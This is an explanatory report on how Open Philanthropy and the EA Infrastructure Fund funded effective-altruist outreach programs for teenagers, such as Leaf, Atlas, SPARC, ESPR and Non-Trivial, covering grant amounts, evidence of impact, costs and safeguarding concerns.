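# Open Philanthropy, Leaf and the funding of effective altruist programs for teenagers

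## Why Open Philanthropy funded programs for young people

Leaf is a nonprofit, started in the UK, that runs courses introducing talented teenagers to global problems, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Open Philanthropy is a US grantmaking organization that for years funded similar programs: camps, fellowships and scholarships for gifted people of school and university age. There is no public record of a grant from Open Philanthropy to Leaf, whose main funder was a separate body, the EA Infrastructure Fund. This report covers both because Open Philanthropy was a large funder of programs like Leaf's, and its staff publicly explained why they thought sixteen-year-olds were worth funding.

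### How Open Philanthropy makes and publishes grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) on November 18, 2025, after helping Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Good Ventures has no full-time staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that the couple set up Open Philanthropy with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for the foundation. In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

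A grant usually starts with an investigator, a staff member who talks to a possible recipient and writes up the case for senior colleagues. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and requires around 20 hours of work from the applicant. If senior staff approve the grant, the organization recommends it to an outside funder, which may be Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity that pays out on the donor's advice) at a body such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The funder runs its own legal checks and may refuse, but over 99.5% of the grants that staff had conditionally approved went through, so in practice the staff decide.

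Outsiders mostly saw only a very short web page about each grant. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* (2024) is typical. It gives the recipient, the month, the amount ($395,608), a one-line purpose, and two sentences noting an earlier grant and the focus area. It leaves out the investigator's argument and the predictions that staff practice making about the outcomes of grants they approve. Such a page is also not an independent assessment. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted the text, the investigator approved it, and the recipient sometimes suggested changes.

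Open Philanthropy published pages for "almost all" of its grants and withheld the rest to protect safety, privacy or impact, for instance where publicity would help a grantee's political opponents. From 2023 it left the names of individuals off most pages. It also grouped some grants together. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions*, for example, reports one total of $6,759,767 for an unnamed set of people over three years. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, noted that the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. For an organization like Leaf, which advertises its courses openly, the lack of a page is good evidence, though not proof, that there was no direct grant.

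### The ideas and the programs

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. For them, the harm of a disaster that ends or permanently damages civilization includes both the immediate deaths and the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. This view leads naturally to concern about global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system out of human control.

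Open Philanthropy had teams that funded work on those risks directly. Another team, formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", worked to increase the number and skill of the people doing such work. Open Philanthropy came to call this capacity building, and one of its job advertisements described the team as working "at one level of indirection" from the problems themselves. At one count, Open Philanthropy credited the team with more than 1,270 grants totaling over $440 million, some of which funded programs for teenagers.

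Four of these programs come up again below. SPARC is a US summer camp that teaches reasoning and decision-making to high school students talented in mathematics and science. FABRIC, an organization based in Czechia, runs SPARC's European counterpart, ESPR, which began in 2016 as EuroSPARC. The Atlas Fellowship offered scholarships and a summer program to high school students. Non-Trivial runs an online fellowship for teenagers who want to work on global problems.

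### The 2021 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy seldom funded unsolicited proposals, so its open call on July 16, 2021 was notable. *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, 2021) invited applications for media projects, such as podcasts and books, and for "programs that engage with promising young people". The second invitation is the clearest public statement of what the funder wanted from a program like Leaf's.

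The age range was 15 to 25. By "promising" Bergal and Zabel meant people suited to building aptitudes for doing research, rising to senior posts in institutions, founding organizations, communicating ideas or building communities. The signs they suggested were unusual gifts in science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate. They wanted programs to cover effective altruism, longtermism, global catastrophic risks, or "rationality", which in these circles means the study of how to reason well (probability, estimation, the common biases). Programs should also put participants in touch with people already working on these problems. They had specific careers in mind, including AI alignment research, policy on synthetic biology and senior roles in national security.

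Open Philanthropy listed SPARC, ESPR, the EA Debate Championship, and the SERI and FHI summer research programs as examples of what it had already supported. It wanted many more programs, and larger ones. It especially encouraged ideas that could grow to reach hundreds or even tens of thousands of people a year, and programs for groups with few other ways into effective altruist circles. One hypothetical example was a free two-week summer school in Oxford for high school students, selected by Olympiad results or test scores. Another was a $20,000 scholarship for undergraduates, with a caution that money attracts people who are interested in nothing else.

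The motive was openly longtermist. In a footnote, the team said it had not thought through how valuable the work would look from any other standpoint. The forum post mentions only improving the long-term future, while a version of the call on Open Philanthropy's website refers to reducing global catastrophic risks "or otherwise" improving the long-term future. This fits a wider change in vocabulary, since Open Philanthropy also renamed its Longtermism team the Global Catastrophic Risks team. The criteria for programs stayed the same.

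When asked about the budget, Bergal said that there was no set maximum and that she expected to run out of good applications before money. A year later, in August 2022, Open Philanthropy reported that it had given out more than $5 million through the call. Of 70 applications with some bearing on effective altruism or longtermism, it had funded 25, rejected 28 and passed 15 to the EA Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants could agree on the form to have their applications passed on. A youth program could therefore apply to Open Philanthropy and receive money from another funder, which makes it harder to infer intentions from a list of grants.

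### From a summer program to a career

Open Philanthropy's reasoning was that a program could find able teenagers and introduce them to a set of ideas before they chose a degree. Some of them would then study something more useful than they otherwise would have, join a student group at university, and in their twenties take jobs that reduce catastrophic risks. Bergal and Zabel initially guessed that people are more open to new ideas when they are young and have fewer commitments.

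Much of the argument had appeared a year earlier in a forum post by Buck Shlegeris (2020), *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, which credited many of its points to Zabel. Earlier attempts, notably Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), had won over few students, and this had made people pessimistic. Shlegeris thought those attempts proved little because they were short and did little to select their audience. He predicted that a few hours of talks would do no better with a few hundred randomly chosen undergraduates. He thought the fair comparison was a student group at a top university, which draws on thousands of pre-selected people and keeps them for months.

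Shlegeris also roughly estimated how much the delay reduces the value of recruiting younger students. High school students are on average four years younger than university students, so if the value of later work is discounted by 10% a year, recruiting a high school freshman is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much as recruiting a college freshman. He thought it plausible that recruiting the younger student would also cost 35% less, which would make the two about equally cost-effective. Both the discount rate and the cost difference were guesses, and changing either would change the result considerably.

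Within months, a funder can learn how many people applied to a program, what their test scores were and what participants thought of it. Within a year or two, it can learn which degrees they chose. Careers take far longer to observe. One commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that the first EuroSPARC took 16- to 19-year-olds in 2016, so most of them should still have been studying in 2020. Even if a participant has a good career, the funder doesn't know what that person would have done without the camp. The early signs may also mislead. Peter Hurford, who had thought a fair amount about SHIC, warned that good students tend to want the approval of authority figures, and may endorse ideas with an enthusiasm that does not last.

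The same discussion shows how little people knew then about how well these programs worked. One commenter couldn't think of anyone in the UK or EU who had come through SPARC, EuroSPARC or SHIC and now worked full-time on effective altruism, and put the success rate below 1%. Another had looked at similar programs and was excited about the career paths of one in three participants, but admitted having an incentive to be optimistic. The estimates differ so widely mostly because the two commenters had different ideas of what counts as success.

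Open Philanthropy's staff knew that the evidence would be thin but did not see that as a reason to hold back. In March 2022 Claire Zabel wrote that she was worried about "measurability bias", meaning a tendency to favor grants that came with impressive numbers or credentials. That worry is reasonable, but it left the decision heavily dependent on the judgment of a few people.

### What the survey found

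The funder's best data came from its own survey, which Eli Rose and Zabel ran between September and November 2020. Rose (2021) wrote up the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* in August 2021, a month after some of them had appeared in the call. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity suggested people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy invited 242 of these people to take part, offering $200 for what turned out to be about three hours' work, and got 217 replies.

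These people first encountered the ideas of effective altruism, or closely related ones, at a median age of 20 and a mean of about 21. Open Philanthropy found that 27% had done so at 18 or younger, though few projects were aimed at that age group at the time. When asked what the best age would have been, respondents gave an average answer of about 16. Many wished they had known about the ideas before university, because it would have changed what they studied. Only five of those who answered wished they had encountered the ideas later.

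The figure of 16 is imprecise. The answers were free text, and Open Philanthropy coded "in high school" as 16, the middle of the range, and "the earlier the better" as 12. It is safer to read the result as "some time in high school". Rose also acknowledged that committed people may want to appear as if they had always been sympathetic, or may project their present beliefs onto their younger selves. Even after allowing for this, he was more hopeful about high school outreach than before.

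A deeper problem is that the survey is, as Rose put it in *Introduction & Takeaways*, "primarily data about success stories". Someone who went to a camp at 16, disliked it and never came back would not be in the sample. The survey can therefore show that early contact is compatible with a career the funder values, but not how often it leads to one.

Other findings supported waiting until university. Among the local and student groups that respondents credited with helping them, university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the total effect. A broader 2019 survey of the movement, which Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours cited in reply to Shlegeris, found that the most engaged members had first heard of effective altruism at a median age of 22. People who got involved at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23, and those who started at 15 or 16 were slightly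 less engaged, though the numbers were small. Engagement is a poor measure of how much good people do, as Todd conceded, but if starting in school gave people a large, lasting advantage, it would probably show up in these figures.

Todd also doubted that there was much to tell a teenager. The advice to go to a good university, take quantitative subjects and do internships was sound, but widely available. He thought the movement had more to add later, when people choose which problem to work on. This challenged the central argument for the programs, because the call relied on the choice of degree as the point when early contact makes a difference. Todd did grant that four more years to think about causes could be worth a lot.

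### Harm and undue influence

The main objection to these programs is that many of the teenagers are minors, often away from home, among impressive adults who hope they will adopt a particular set of ideas and perhaps pursue a particular career.

Part of the worry is about safeguarding. ESPR had let a man who later faced credible accusations of serious abuse assist at a camp. He had invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped to run the program, later called the decision to involve him particularly unwise and said it did not believe any students had been harmed. Shlegeris had mentioned the risk of abuse in a single line near the end of his post. A commenter replied that it deserved far more, and that the record was a strong reason to stop unless organizers could show they had learned from it.

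The other part is harder to define. Shlegeris himself feared that young people who came to these circles too early might feel cut off from ordinary society, give up intellectual hobbies such as mathematics for its own sake, or become disoriented by thinking about AI risk. A former ESPR participant, who first went at 17 and valued it greatly, still found outreach to schoolchildren more ethically questionable than outreach to students, because schoolchildren are more impressionable. Someone replied that teenagers will absorb some set of values anyway, but others objected that few encounter influence this strong and deliberate. *Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people*, a later forum essay, describes how a student can end up with all their friends, housing and job prospects within the movement and find it very hard to leave. The essay relies on a handful of anecdotes,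 and its author did not know how common such cases were.

This objection is awkward for Open Philanthropy because critics are worried about contact with admired people in the field, which the funder requested in its call. That contact is supposed to be what makes a program work, but it is also the most likely route to undue influence.

Bergal and Zabel called this work "a sensitive area" and wrote that such programs could do harm by putting young people where they might have negative experiences. They encouraged applicants to employ staff who had worked with the age group and who could discuss new ideas while respecting young people's intellectual autonomy. They also referred applicants for advice to the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations. The call did not require background checks, rules on contact between adults and minors,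 or any role for parents. An investigator could still ask about these later in the application process, but that stage was not public.

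## Who paid for Leaf, 2021 to 2024

Leaf's money came mainly from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that build the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor to that fund in 2022, so some of its money very probably reached Leaf. There is no known public record of a direct grant from Open Philanthropy to Leaf, to Alex Holness-Tofts (who started it in 2021), or to Jamie Harris for running it from 2022.

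### The search for a direct grant

Open Philanthropy published small grants for this kind of work, even to individuals. It reported giving £142,793 (about $165,257) to Peter McIntyre for a retreat and an early-stage project to introduce high school students to effective altruism. A similar grant to Leaf would probably have had its own page. But a grouped entry, such as the roughly $2.2 million that Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded for undergraduate scholarships, could in principle include someone who worked on Leaf.

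Two coincidences make Open Philanthropy's funding of Leaf look better documented than it is. A $20 million grant went to "LEAF" in September 2024, but that is the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Open Philanthropy manages and which pays for work against lead poisoning. And when Harris introduced Leaf on the effective altruism forum in 2023, Harris mentioned co-founding an "Open Phil-funded" nonprofit. That was an earlier organization that helped people do more good for animals. The description fits Animal Advocacy Careers, which is listed among Harris's projects in Happenstance's *Jamie Harris*, an automatically compiled profile. According to Open Philanthropy's *Animal Advocacy Careers* (2020), that group received $432,000 over two years from the funder's farm animal welfare program, which had nothing to do with teenagers.

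### The grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund

Most of the fund's managers worked part-time and had other jobs in the movement. One of them in 2021 was Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated Leaf's first two applications. A year earlier, he had made much of the case for high school outreach in a forum post. The fund granted Holness-Tofts $37,800 for six months' salary to work on outreach to talented 16- to 18-year-olds in the UK (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). Two months later it added $41,257 to expand and improve an October course on longtermism, bringing the total to $79,057.

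The published reasons are brief. Shlegeris was "generally excited about high school outreach" and thought Holness-Tofts, who had helped write the curriculum for a widely used introductory course on effective altruism, was particularly well suited to it. The managers described the work as a careful experiment. In those months, they approved 71% of the applications they considered in full.

Under a rule announced in the same report, the fund would not, by default, support organizations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to ask for more, because a project funded by both might end up with more money than Open Philanthropy intended. The rule allowed exceptions and did not cover individuals, so Leaf's grants from the fund are only weak evidence that it had no direct grant from Open Philanthropy.

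Holness-Tofts did not expect to be free to run another course in 2022. The fund therefore gave Charlotte Darnell $5,400 to hold online meetups for the first participants and look for someone to continue the project (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, *September-December 2021*, 2022). Harris, who had taught full-time for three years and then worked as a researcher at a longtermist think tank, took over in February 2022.

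Harris then received $317,062 for Leaf's courses, the largest known grant. Lists of the fund's grants put it under 2022, while Leaf dates its main grant to early 2023. These are probably the same grant, approved in 2022 and paid in 2023. Some lists show the grant twice, which is more likely a duplicate entry than a second grant of the same size.

The public has a stated reason for the $37,800 grant but not for this one, which was more than eight times as large. After 2021 the fund's managers were short of time and stopped writing up most of their decisions. They moved to a public list, EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which gives only basic details. In *June 2023*, Barnes and Zhang (2023) covered 264 grants from 2022, worth $11.3 million, in a single paragraph and discussed a handful from 2023, none of them Leaf's.

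That report mentions Leaf in connection with someone else's grant. The fund gave $10,000 to the organizers of a one-day conference for high school students in Birmingham, who had asked for $5,025. The organizers had strong references from people who had supported them at programs "like LEAF and Non-Trivial".

### How far Open Philanthropy was an indirect funder

In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the fund $500,000, a small share of the more than $5 million the fund expected to hand out that year. But by November the fund had committed nearly all its money, and its managers thought only large donors such as Open Philanthropy could fill a funding gap of over $3 million a year.

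In February 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $7,783,000 over two years to be shared by the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund concerned mainly with catastrophic risks (Good Ventures, *Effective Altruism Funds*, 2022). It later added $4,929,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund alone. In a fundraising appeal, the fund manager Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, put Open Philanthropy's share of the EA Infrastructure Fund's 2022 income at 84% (Linch, 2023).

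That share of Harris's $317,062 grant is about $266,000. This is a rough estimate, because nobody can trace particular dollars through a pooled fund. The fund took in about $10 million in 2022 but paid out $13 million, so it must have spent some older money. If none of that older money came from Open Philanthropy, its share of the payments falls to about 65%, or $205,000 of the grant. The percentage may also be different if the grant belongs to 2023. On any of these assumptions, Open Philanthropy probably supplied most of the money.

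No one has shown that Open Philanthropy itself chose to fund Leaf. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), its grants to EA Funds came with minimal restrictions, and as an organization it saw little of what the funds did. But the people at the two organizations overlapped a good deal. Max Daniel, who had chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund since mid-2021, also joined Open Philanthropy's community-growth team in November 2022. Daniel's supervisor there, Claire Zabel, had co-written the 2021 call for proposals, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and met its head regularly. If the Infrastructure Fund made Leaf's main grant in early 2023, its chair was then an Open Philanthropy employee who volunteered for the fund. Whether Daniel had any part in that decision is not public.

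Open Philanthropy also influenced the fund less directly. Some of the fund's managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker believed necessary. Such a manager may fund what the big donor would like without being asked. This influence would be hard to detect in Leaf's case, because the fund's managers and Open Philanthropy's staff already agreed that outreach to teenagers was promising.

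The two organizations began to separate in August 2023. Daniel stepped down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed support with a temporary match, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. They hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with it. Open Philanthropy's funding continued. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records $5,026,513 for EA Funds that December, in addition to the $3,150,000 that Good Ventures lists from May. This probably mattered little to Leaf, which was still funded mostly by its early-2023 grant at the end of 2024.

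### From residential camps to online courses

Leaf made one grant last so long by giving up the expensive version of its program. Harris explained the change in a 2024 review, *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, which is frank about what failed. The table shows applications from the first pilot to the summer after the review.

| Program | Format | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Building a Better Future, October 2021 | Residential | about 70 |
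| Building a Better Future, August 2022 | Residential | 174 |
| Courses on degree choice and global problems, early 2023 | Online | 138 |
| Changemakers Fellowship, August 2023 | Residential | 755 |
| History to Shape History, late 2023 | Online | 153 |
| Three courses, early 2024 | Online | 1,563 |
| Summer courses, 2024 | Online | over 3,500 |

For the 2021 pilot, the organizers wrote to about 200 schools and accepted 16 students, all of whom attended. If the fund's first two grants went entirely to this course, it cost about $4,900 per student, though that includes Holness-Tofts's salary and the work of setting up the program.

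Harris repeated the format in 2022. That year, 36% of participants had the highest grade in all their GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16, compared with 0.6% nationally. Participants seemed to change their minds about which problems mattered most, but their longer-term engagement was disappointing. Harris also saw some anecdotal evidence that the worries about outreach to this age group were justified, such as students feeling overwhelmed.

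The early 2023 courses tested a cheaper format and, incidentally, Open Philanthropy's idea that early contact can change what people study. Harris compared a course about choosing a degree with one about the world's most pressing problems. The degree course attracted less interest, but it affected which degrees participants chose. This supports the idea but doesn't show that the new choices were better.

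Leaf's last big residential was the Changemakers Fellowship, a week in an Oxford college followed by mentoring, with about 50 places. This time Harris wanted a better test than asking participants whether they had enjoyed it, and worked with Michael Noetel, a researcher whose work on institutional decision-making the fund had also supported. After three months, they compared accepted applicants with those who had narrowly missed a place, adjusting statistically for differences between the groups. Applicants just below the cut-off should resemble those just above it, so they give a rough idea of what the participants would have done anyway, a comparison that Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey lacked.

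Harris found some evidence of positive changes, but less than people had hoped for given the program's cost, and guessed that the 2023 residential was about one-third as cost-effective as the one in 2022. Part of that apparent decline may reflect better measurement, because the 2022 program had no comparison group of this kind. The 2023 study was also limited because the organizers did not assign places at random, a program with 50 places gives a small sample, and three months is too short to observe effects on careers. Harris kept the detailed figures in a 50-page internal document, available on request. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the program had a small effect or the sample was too small to detect one.

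It was enough for Harris to shelve residentials indefinitely. While waiting for the results, Harris had run History to Shape History, an online course built around a school subject. The funding application had proposed holding such courses in person over a weekend, but the earlier online trials had gone well, and feedback suggested that meeting in person would not raise demand enough to justify the cost. Only 153 people applied, but participants reported changing their university and career plans about as often as those on the residential had, and they reported a larger shift towards effective altruism. By then Harris was pessimistic enough about Leaf to apply for other jobs.

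A small internship scheme that began in December 2023 did little to help. By the time of the review, one of the six participants had completed a clearly successful placement, one placement seemed to have been a slight net loss for the host organization, one participant had stopped early or paused, one never started, and two were just beginning.

The early 2024 courses made Harris optimistic again. A former participant's TikTok video had reached 100,000 views, and the courses received ten times as many applications as the previous online course. The Mathematics of Morality drew five times as many applications as Dilemmas and Dangers in AI and ten times as many as the history course. Teenagers seemed more likely to sign up for a subject they already loved than for a global problem. But 68% of the AI course's Fellows, the students who got the most support, signed up for a further course, compared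 with 32% on the other two.

Most Fellows said they had changed their career plans, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 9 out of 10. Those scores are good, but they come from keen students at the end of a course, with no comparison group. The one time Leaf did use a comparison group, the benefits looked smaller than hoped. Harris has a stronger case that the online courses are inexpensive than that they are effective.

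### What the courses cost, and the appeal of 2024

The early 2024 courses cost about £30,000 in total. Harris put this at £250 per completed Fellow, or £40 per completion at any level, which implies about 120 Fellows and 750 completions. In the £40 figure, a student who worked through the material alone counts the same as one who joined weekly discussions in a group of about five. Even £250 is a small fraction of the cost of a place on the 2021 residential. At these prices, $317,062 would pay for about eight rounds of courses.

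Jonah Boucher, who succeeded Harris as managing director, later gave slightly different figures. In a comment on the appeal *Leaf's Past Successes and Uncertain Future*, Boucher (2024) estimated that the same courses cost £199 per completed Fellow and £1,237 per "highly engaged EA". If the total was still £30,000, that would mean about 150 Fellows and about 24 highly engaged EAs, but Boucher did not explain in the comment how Leaf decided who counted as highly engaged. Boucher was replying to a reader who had also asked how much Leaf had received from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Boucher did not give that amount but offered more data on request.

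By late 2024 Leaf was reaching far more people than its founders had. That year it counted about 250 Fellows who finished, 250 "Finalists" who received less support, and 1,200 independent learners. Boucher thought Leaf had probably led more students bound for top universities to spend ten hours on how to do the most good than all the UK's university effective altruism groups combined. That comparison only measures attention, though, and a university group that keeps someone for three years may do more with fewer people.

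Leaf had enough money left from the fund to run courses in summer 2025, and asked for £70,000 (about $90,000) to keep going and expand over the following 6 to 12 months. It planned to roughly halve the cost per Fellow, mainly by enlarging discussion groups from about five students to between 10 and 30. Boucher had approached several funders. One, which Boucher did not name, had refused without giving a reason, and none of the others had promised anything.

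Parents were the only new source of income. In *Leaf Courses*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Boucher reported £16,616 from participants' parents and guardians in 2024, a little under a quarter of what Leaf was asking for. The appeal raised nothing. Boucher warned that without new support the staff might have to look for other jobs, and said that if Leaf closed, it would return or donate any remaining money to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

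## Grants to the Atlas Fellowship, Non-Trivial, ESPR and SPARC

Open Philanthropy gave about $21 million to the four programs and a smaller debate camp, the Apollo Fellowship. It awarded at least $13.5 million of this in 2022, compared with no more than $2.5 million in the previous six years. The table leaves out the final grants of 2024 and 2025. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a US nonprofit that teaches reasoning and received the early grants for SPARC and ESPR. A dash means that Open Philanthropy did not state the grant's length.

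| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC, via CFAR | $304,000 | 2 years | Support for the camp, including a logistics manager |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC, via CFAR | $120,000 | One summer | Pilot of a European SPARC |
| May 2017 | ESPR, via CFAR | $340,000 | 2 years | Two-week summer workshop |
| January 2018 | SPARC, via CFAR | $560,000 | 2 years | SPARC and related activities |
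| Probably about 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 | 2 years | General support |
| March 2022 | Atlas, via the Centre for Effective Altruism | $5,000,000 | – | Summer program and scholarships |
| May 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 | – | General support, including a residency for alumni |
| July 2022 | Non-Trivial | about $1,005,000 | – | General support |
| July 2022 | Apollo Fellowship | about $321,838 | – | Debate camp on effective altruism |
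| August 2022 | SPARC, via CFAR | $700,000 | 2 years | Support for the camp |
| December 2022 | Atlas | $1,800,000 | – | General support |
| April 2023 | Atlas | $2,000,000 | – | General support |
| May 2023 | Non-Trivial | $315,894 | – | Online fellowship |
| October 2023 | Non-Trivial | about $1,264,691 | – | Online fellowship |
| February 2024 | FABRIC | $1,436,000 | 2 years | General support |
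| Date unconfirmed | Peter McIntyre | about $165,257 | – | Retreat and early-stage project for high schoolers |
| Date unconfirmed | FABRIC | $500,000 | 2 years | Free camps |

### SPARC, ESPR and the debate camp

In 2015 SPARC had a budget of about $90,000, no full-time staff and mostly unpaid organizers. They included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then graduate students and later well-known AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) explains the reasons for the first grant at unusual length. The $304,000 would pay for alumni events, travel and half the salary of a logistics manager, which would free the organizers for other work that the funder valued.

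Open Philanthropy based its case mainly on the people involved. It thought very highly of several instructors, and many of the students had done well in national or international mathematics competitions. It hoped that some of them would become more aware of effective altruism and the risks from advanced AI, but admitted that the impact of a three-year-old camp for high schoolers was difficult to assess. Its main reservation was that CFAR, whose management it doubted, would supervise the new employee. It also listed five questions to ask SPARC later, all of them about the logistics manager or corporate fundraising and none about what the students went on to do.

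The European camp began with $120,000 from a $1,035,000 Open Philanthropy grant to CFAR. The money was for an eight-day pilot with ten instructors and roughly 20 students, or about $6,000 per student. Open Philanthropy believed the pilot would probably not happen without it. This time it planned to ask whether the camp had attracted good students and whether they had enjoyed it. It set a harder test for CFAR's workshops, which the same grant supported, by asking for documented changes in alumni's plans.

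The pilot became ESPR. The next grant supported a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19, according to Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017). If ESPR took 40 students in each of the two years, the grant came to $4,250 per place, close to the cost per place of Leaf's first residential. Open Philanthropy gave another $510,000 after ESPR separated from CFAR.

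Good Ventures' *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $4,715,000 in May 2022, more than nine times the previous grant. Part of it was for an alumni residency in London, and someone who attended the first camp at 19 would have been about 25 by then. Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the money was for teenagers.

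Open Philanthropy later gave FABRIC, which runs ESPR, $500,000 for free camps where talented young people discuss rationality, and a further $1,436,000 for general support. The second grant dates from February 2024, according to *Grant* (2026) on Longterm Wiki, a site that checks grant records against their sources. Totals that count only grants in ESPR's own name omit both.

SPARC's grants grew much more slowly, from $560,000 in January 2018 to $700,000 in August 2022. Its three ordinary grants together come to about a third of ESPR's single grant in 2022.

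The Apollo Fellowship was a summer camp for competitive debaters in high school or their first year of college. Unlike SPARC and ESPR, it was openly about effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totaling about $321,838, which Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship — Effective Altruism Debate Camp* dates to July 2022.

### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas received more money than any other program, all within about 13 months. Open Philanthropy lists three grants totaling $8.8 million. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed mainly by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave another $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy made its second grant to Atlas in December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed, but there is no public evidence that the grant was meant to replace lost money.

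Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third co-founder started the Atlas Fellowship. At its launch in April 2022, it offered about 100 high school students from anywhere in the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program (Atlas Fellowship, 2022). Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote that Atlas also paid for Lin's place on the Century Fellowship, a two-year Open Philanthropy program for people early in their careers.

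Applicants had to solve puzzles. In one, Brett has a certain gene, Darius doesn't, and it is unknown whether Carmen does. Brett is analyzing Carmen's genes and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Applicants had to say whether anyone with the gene is analyzing the genes of someone without it. The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, she is analyzing Darius's genes, and if she doesn't, Brett is analyzing hers. Applicants who passed this stage wrote longer answers and had a video interview.

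The scholarship was the most disputed part of the Atlas Fellowship. Atlas offered school students $50,000, while Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had suggested $20,000 for undergraduates. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that SPARC and ESPR already attracted very able students without paying them, and thought half the sum might draw nearly the same applicants. Some fellows replied that the money was useful because they could spend it on tutoring, research or travel as well as tuition. Others argued that a few exceptional people may do most of the good, so it is worth paying a great deal to attract one. This argument holds only if a selection process can recognize such people at 17, which Atlas was too new to have shown.

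Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 in its second year. Atlas could have tested the critics' claim by comparing the applicants from the two years, but there is no known public comparison.

Even without the scholarships, the camps were expensive. The five camps in 2022 cost about $2.9 million and hosted 106 students, or around $27,000 per student, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile that draws on the nonprofit's tax returns. Full scholarships for all 106 would have cost $5.3 million, so the $2.9 million cannot include all the scholarships. A place with a full scholarship may have cost as much as $77,000. Fellows drew their scholarship money slowly, and Atlas paid out $688,100 of it in 2024, after the program had closed.

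Atlas Fellowship reported that it had 111 participants and that more than 80% of them answered its anonymous surveys. Fellows rated their satisfaction at 9 out of 10, just after the program and again several months later. The median fellow reported using reasoning techniques, such as adjusting how confident they were in a belief, about once a week, up from once a month before the program. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it includes a baseline, but the fellows were describing their own habits, they knew which answer the program hoped for, and there was no comparison group. The organizers guessed that the program had been fairly transformative for about 30% of fellows.

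In the same post, Atlas said it aimed at "intellectual and entrepreneurial development" and stressed that it did not select students for agreement with its values or try to change their career plans. Open Philanthropy had described the fellowship as a way to help students "pursue highly impactful careers" and had counted the grant as part of its community-building work. The two descriptions are compatible, since a program can leave students free to choose and still hope for a certain outcome. Atlas's approach partly answers the worry about undue influence, but it also means that Atlas could have met its own goals without producing the results Open Philanthropy was paying for.

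Vollmer announced the closure in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). Vollmer had wanted to reach hundreds of students a year, but funding conditions had changed and were unlikely to support that. The program had helped exceptional young people to start ambitious projects, though less than Vollmer had hoped. Because AI was advancing so quickly, Vollmer and other staff also thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

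Open Philanthropy was still funding the field at this point. It had made its largest grant to Non-Trivial a month earlier, and it gave FABRIC $1,436,000 three months later. The loss of the FTX money probably explains part of the change in funding, but Vollmer did not name any funder. For the second reason, Vollmer mentioned a thorough evaluation of the program's impact but gave no figures from it.

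The staff's move to AI safety raises doubts about the value of every program of this kind. A 16-year-old needs at least several years to become a researcher or a policy adviser. If the most important decisions about AI will come sooner than that, introducing teenagers to the problem is worth much less than it seemed in 2021, and an experienced organizer may do better to work on AI safety directly.

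### Non-Trivial

Peter McIntyre, who founded Non-Trivial, had previously set up the advising service and job board at 80,000 Hours. His early-stage project for high school students was probably Non-Trivial's forerunner, though Open Philanthropy did not name the project. The first grant to Non-Trivial was £766,380 plus $64,800, for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023) dates this support to July 2022 and adds $315,894 for the online fellowship. The largest grant followed in October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program (October 2023)* (2023). The three grants total about $2.6 million, excluding McIntyre's earlier grant.

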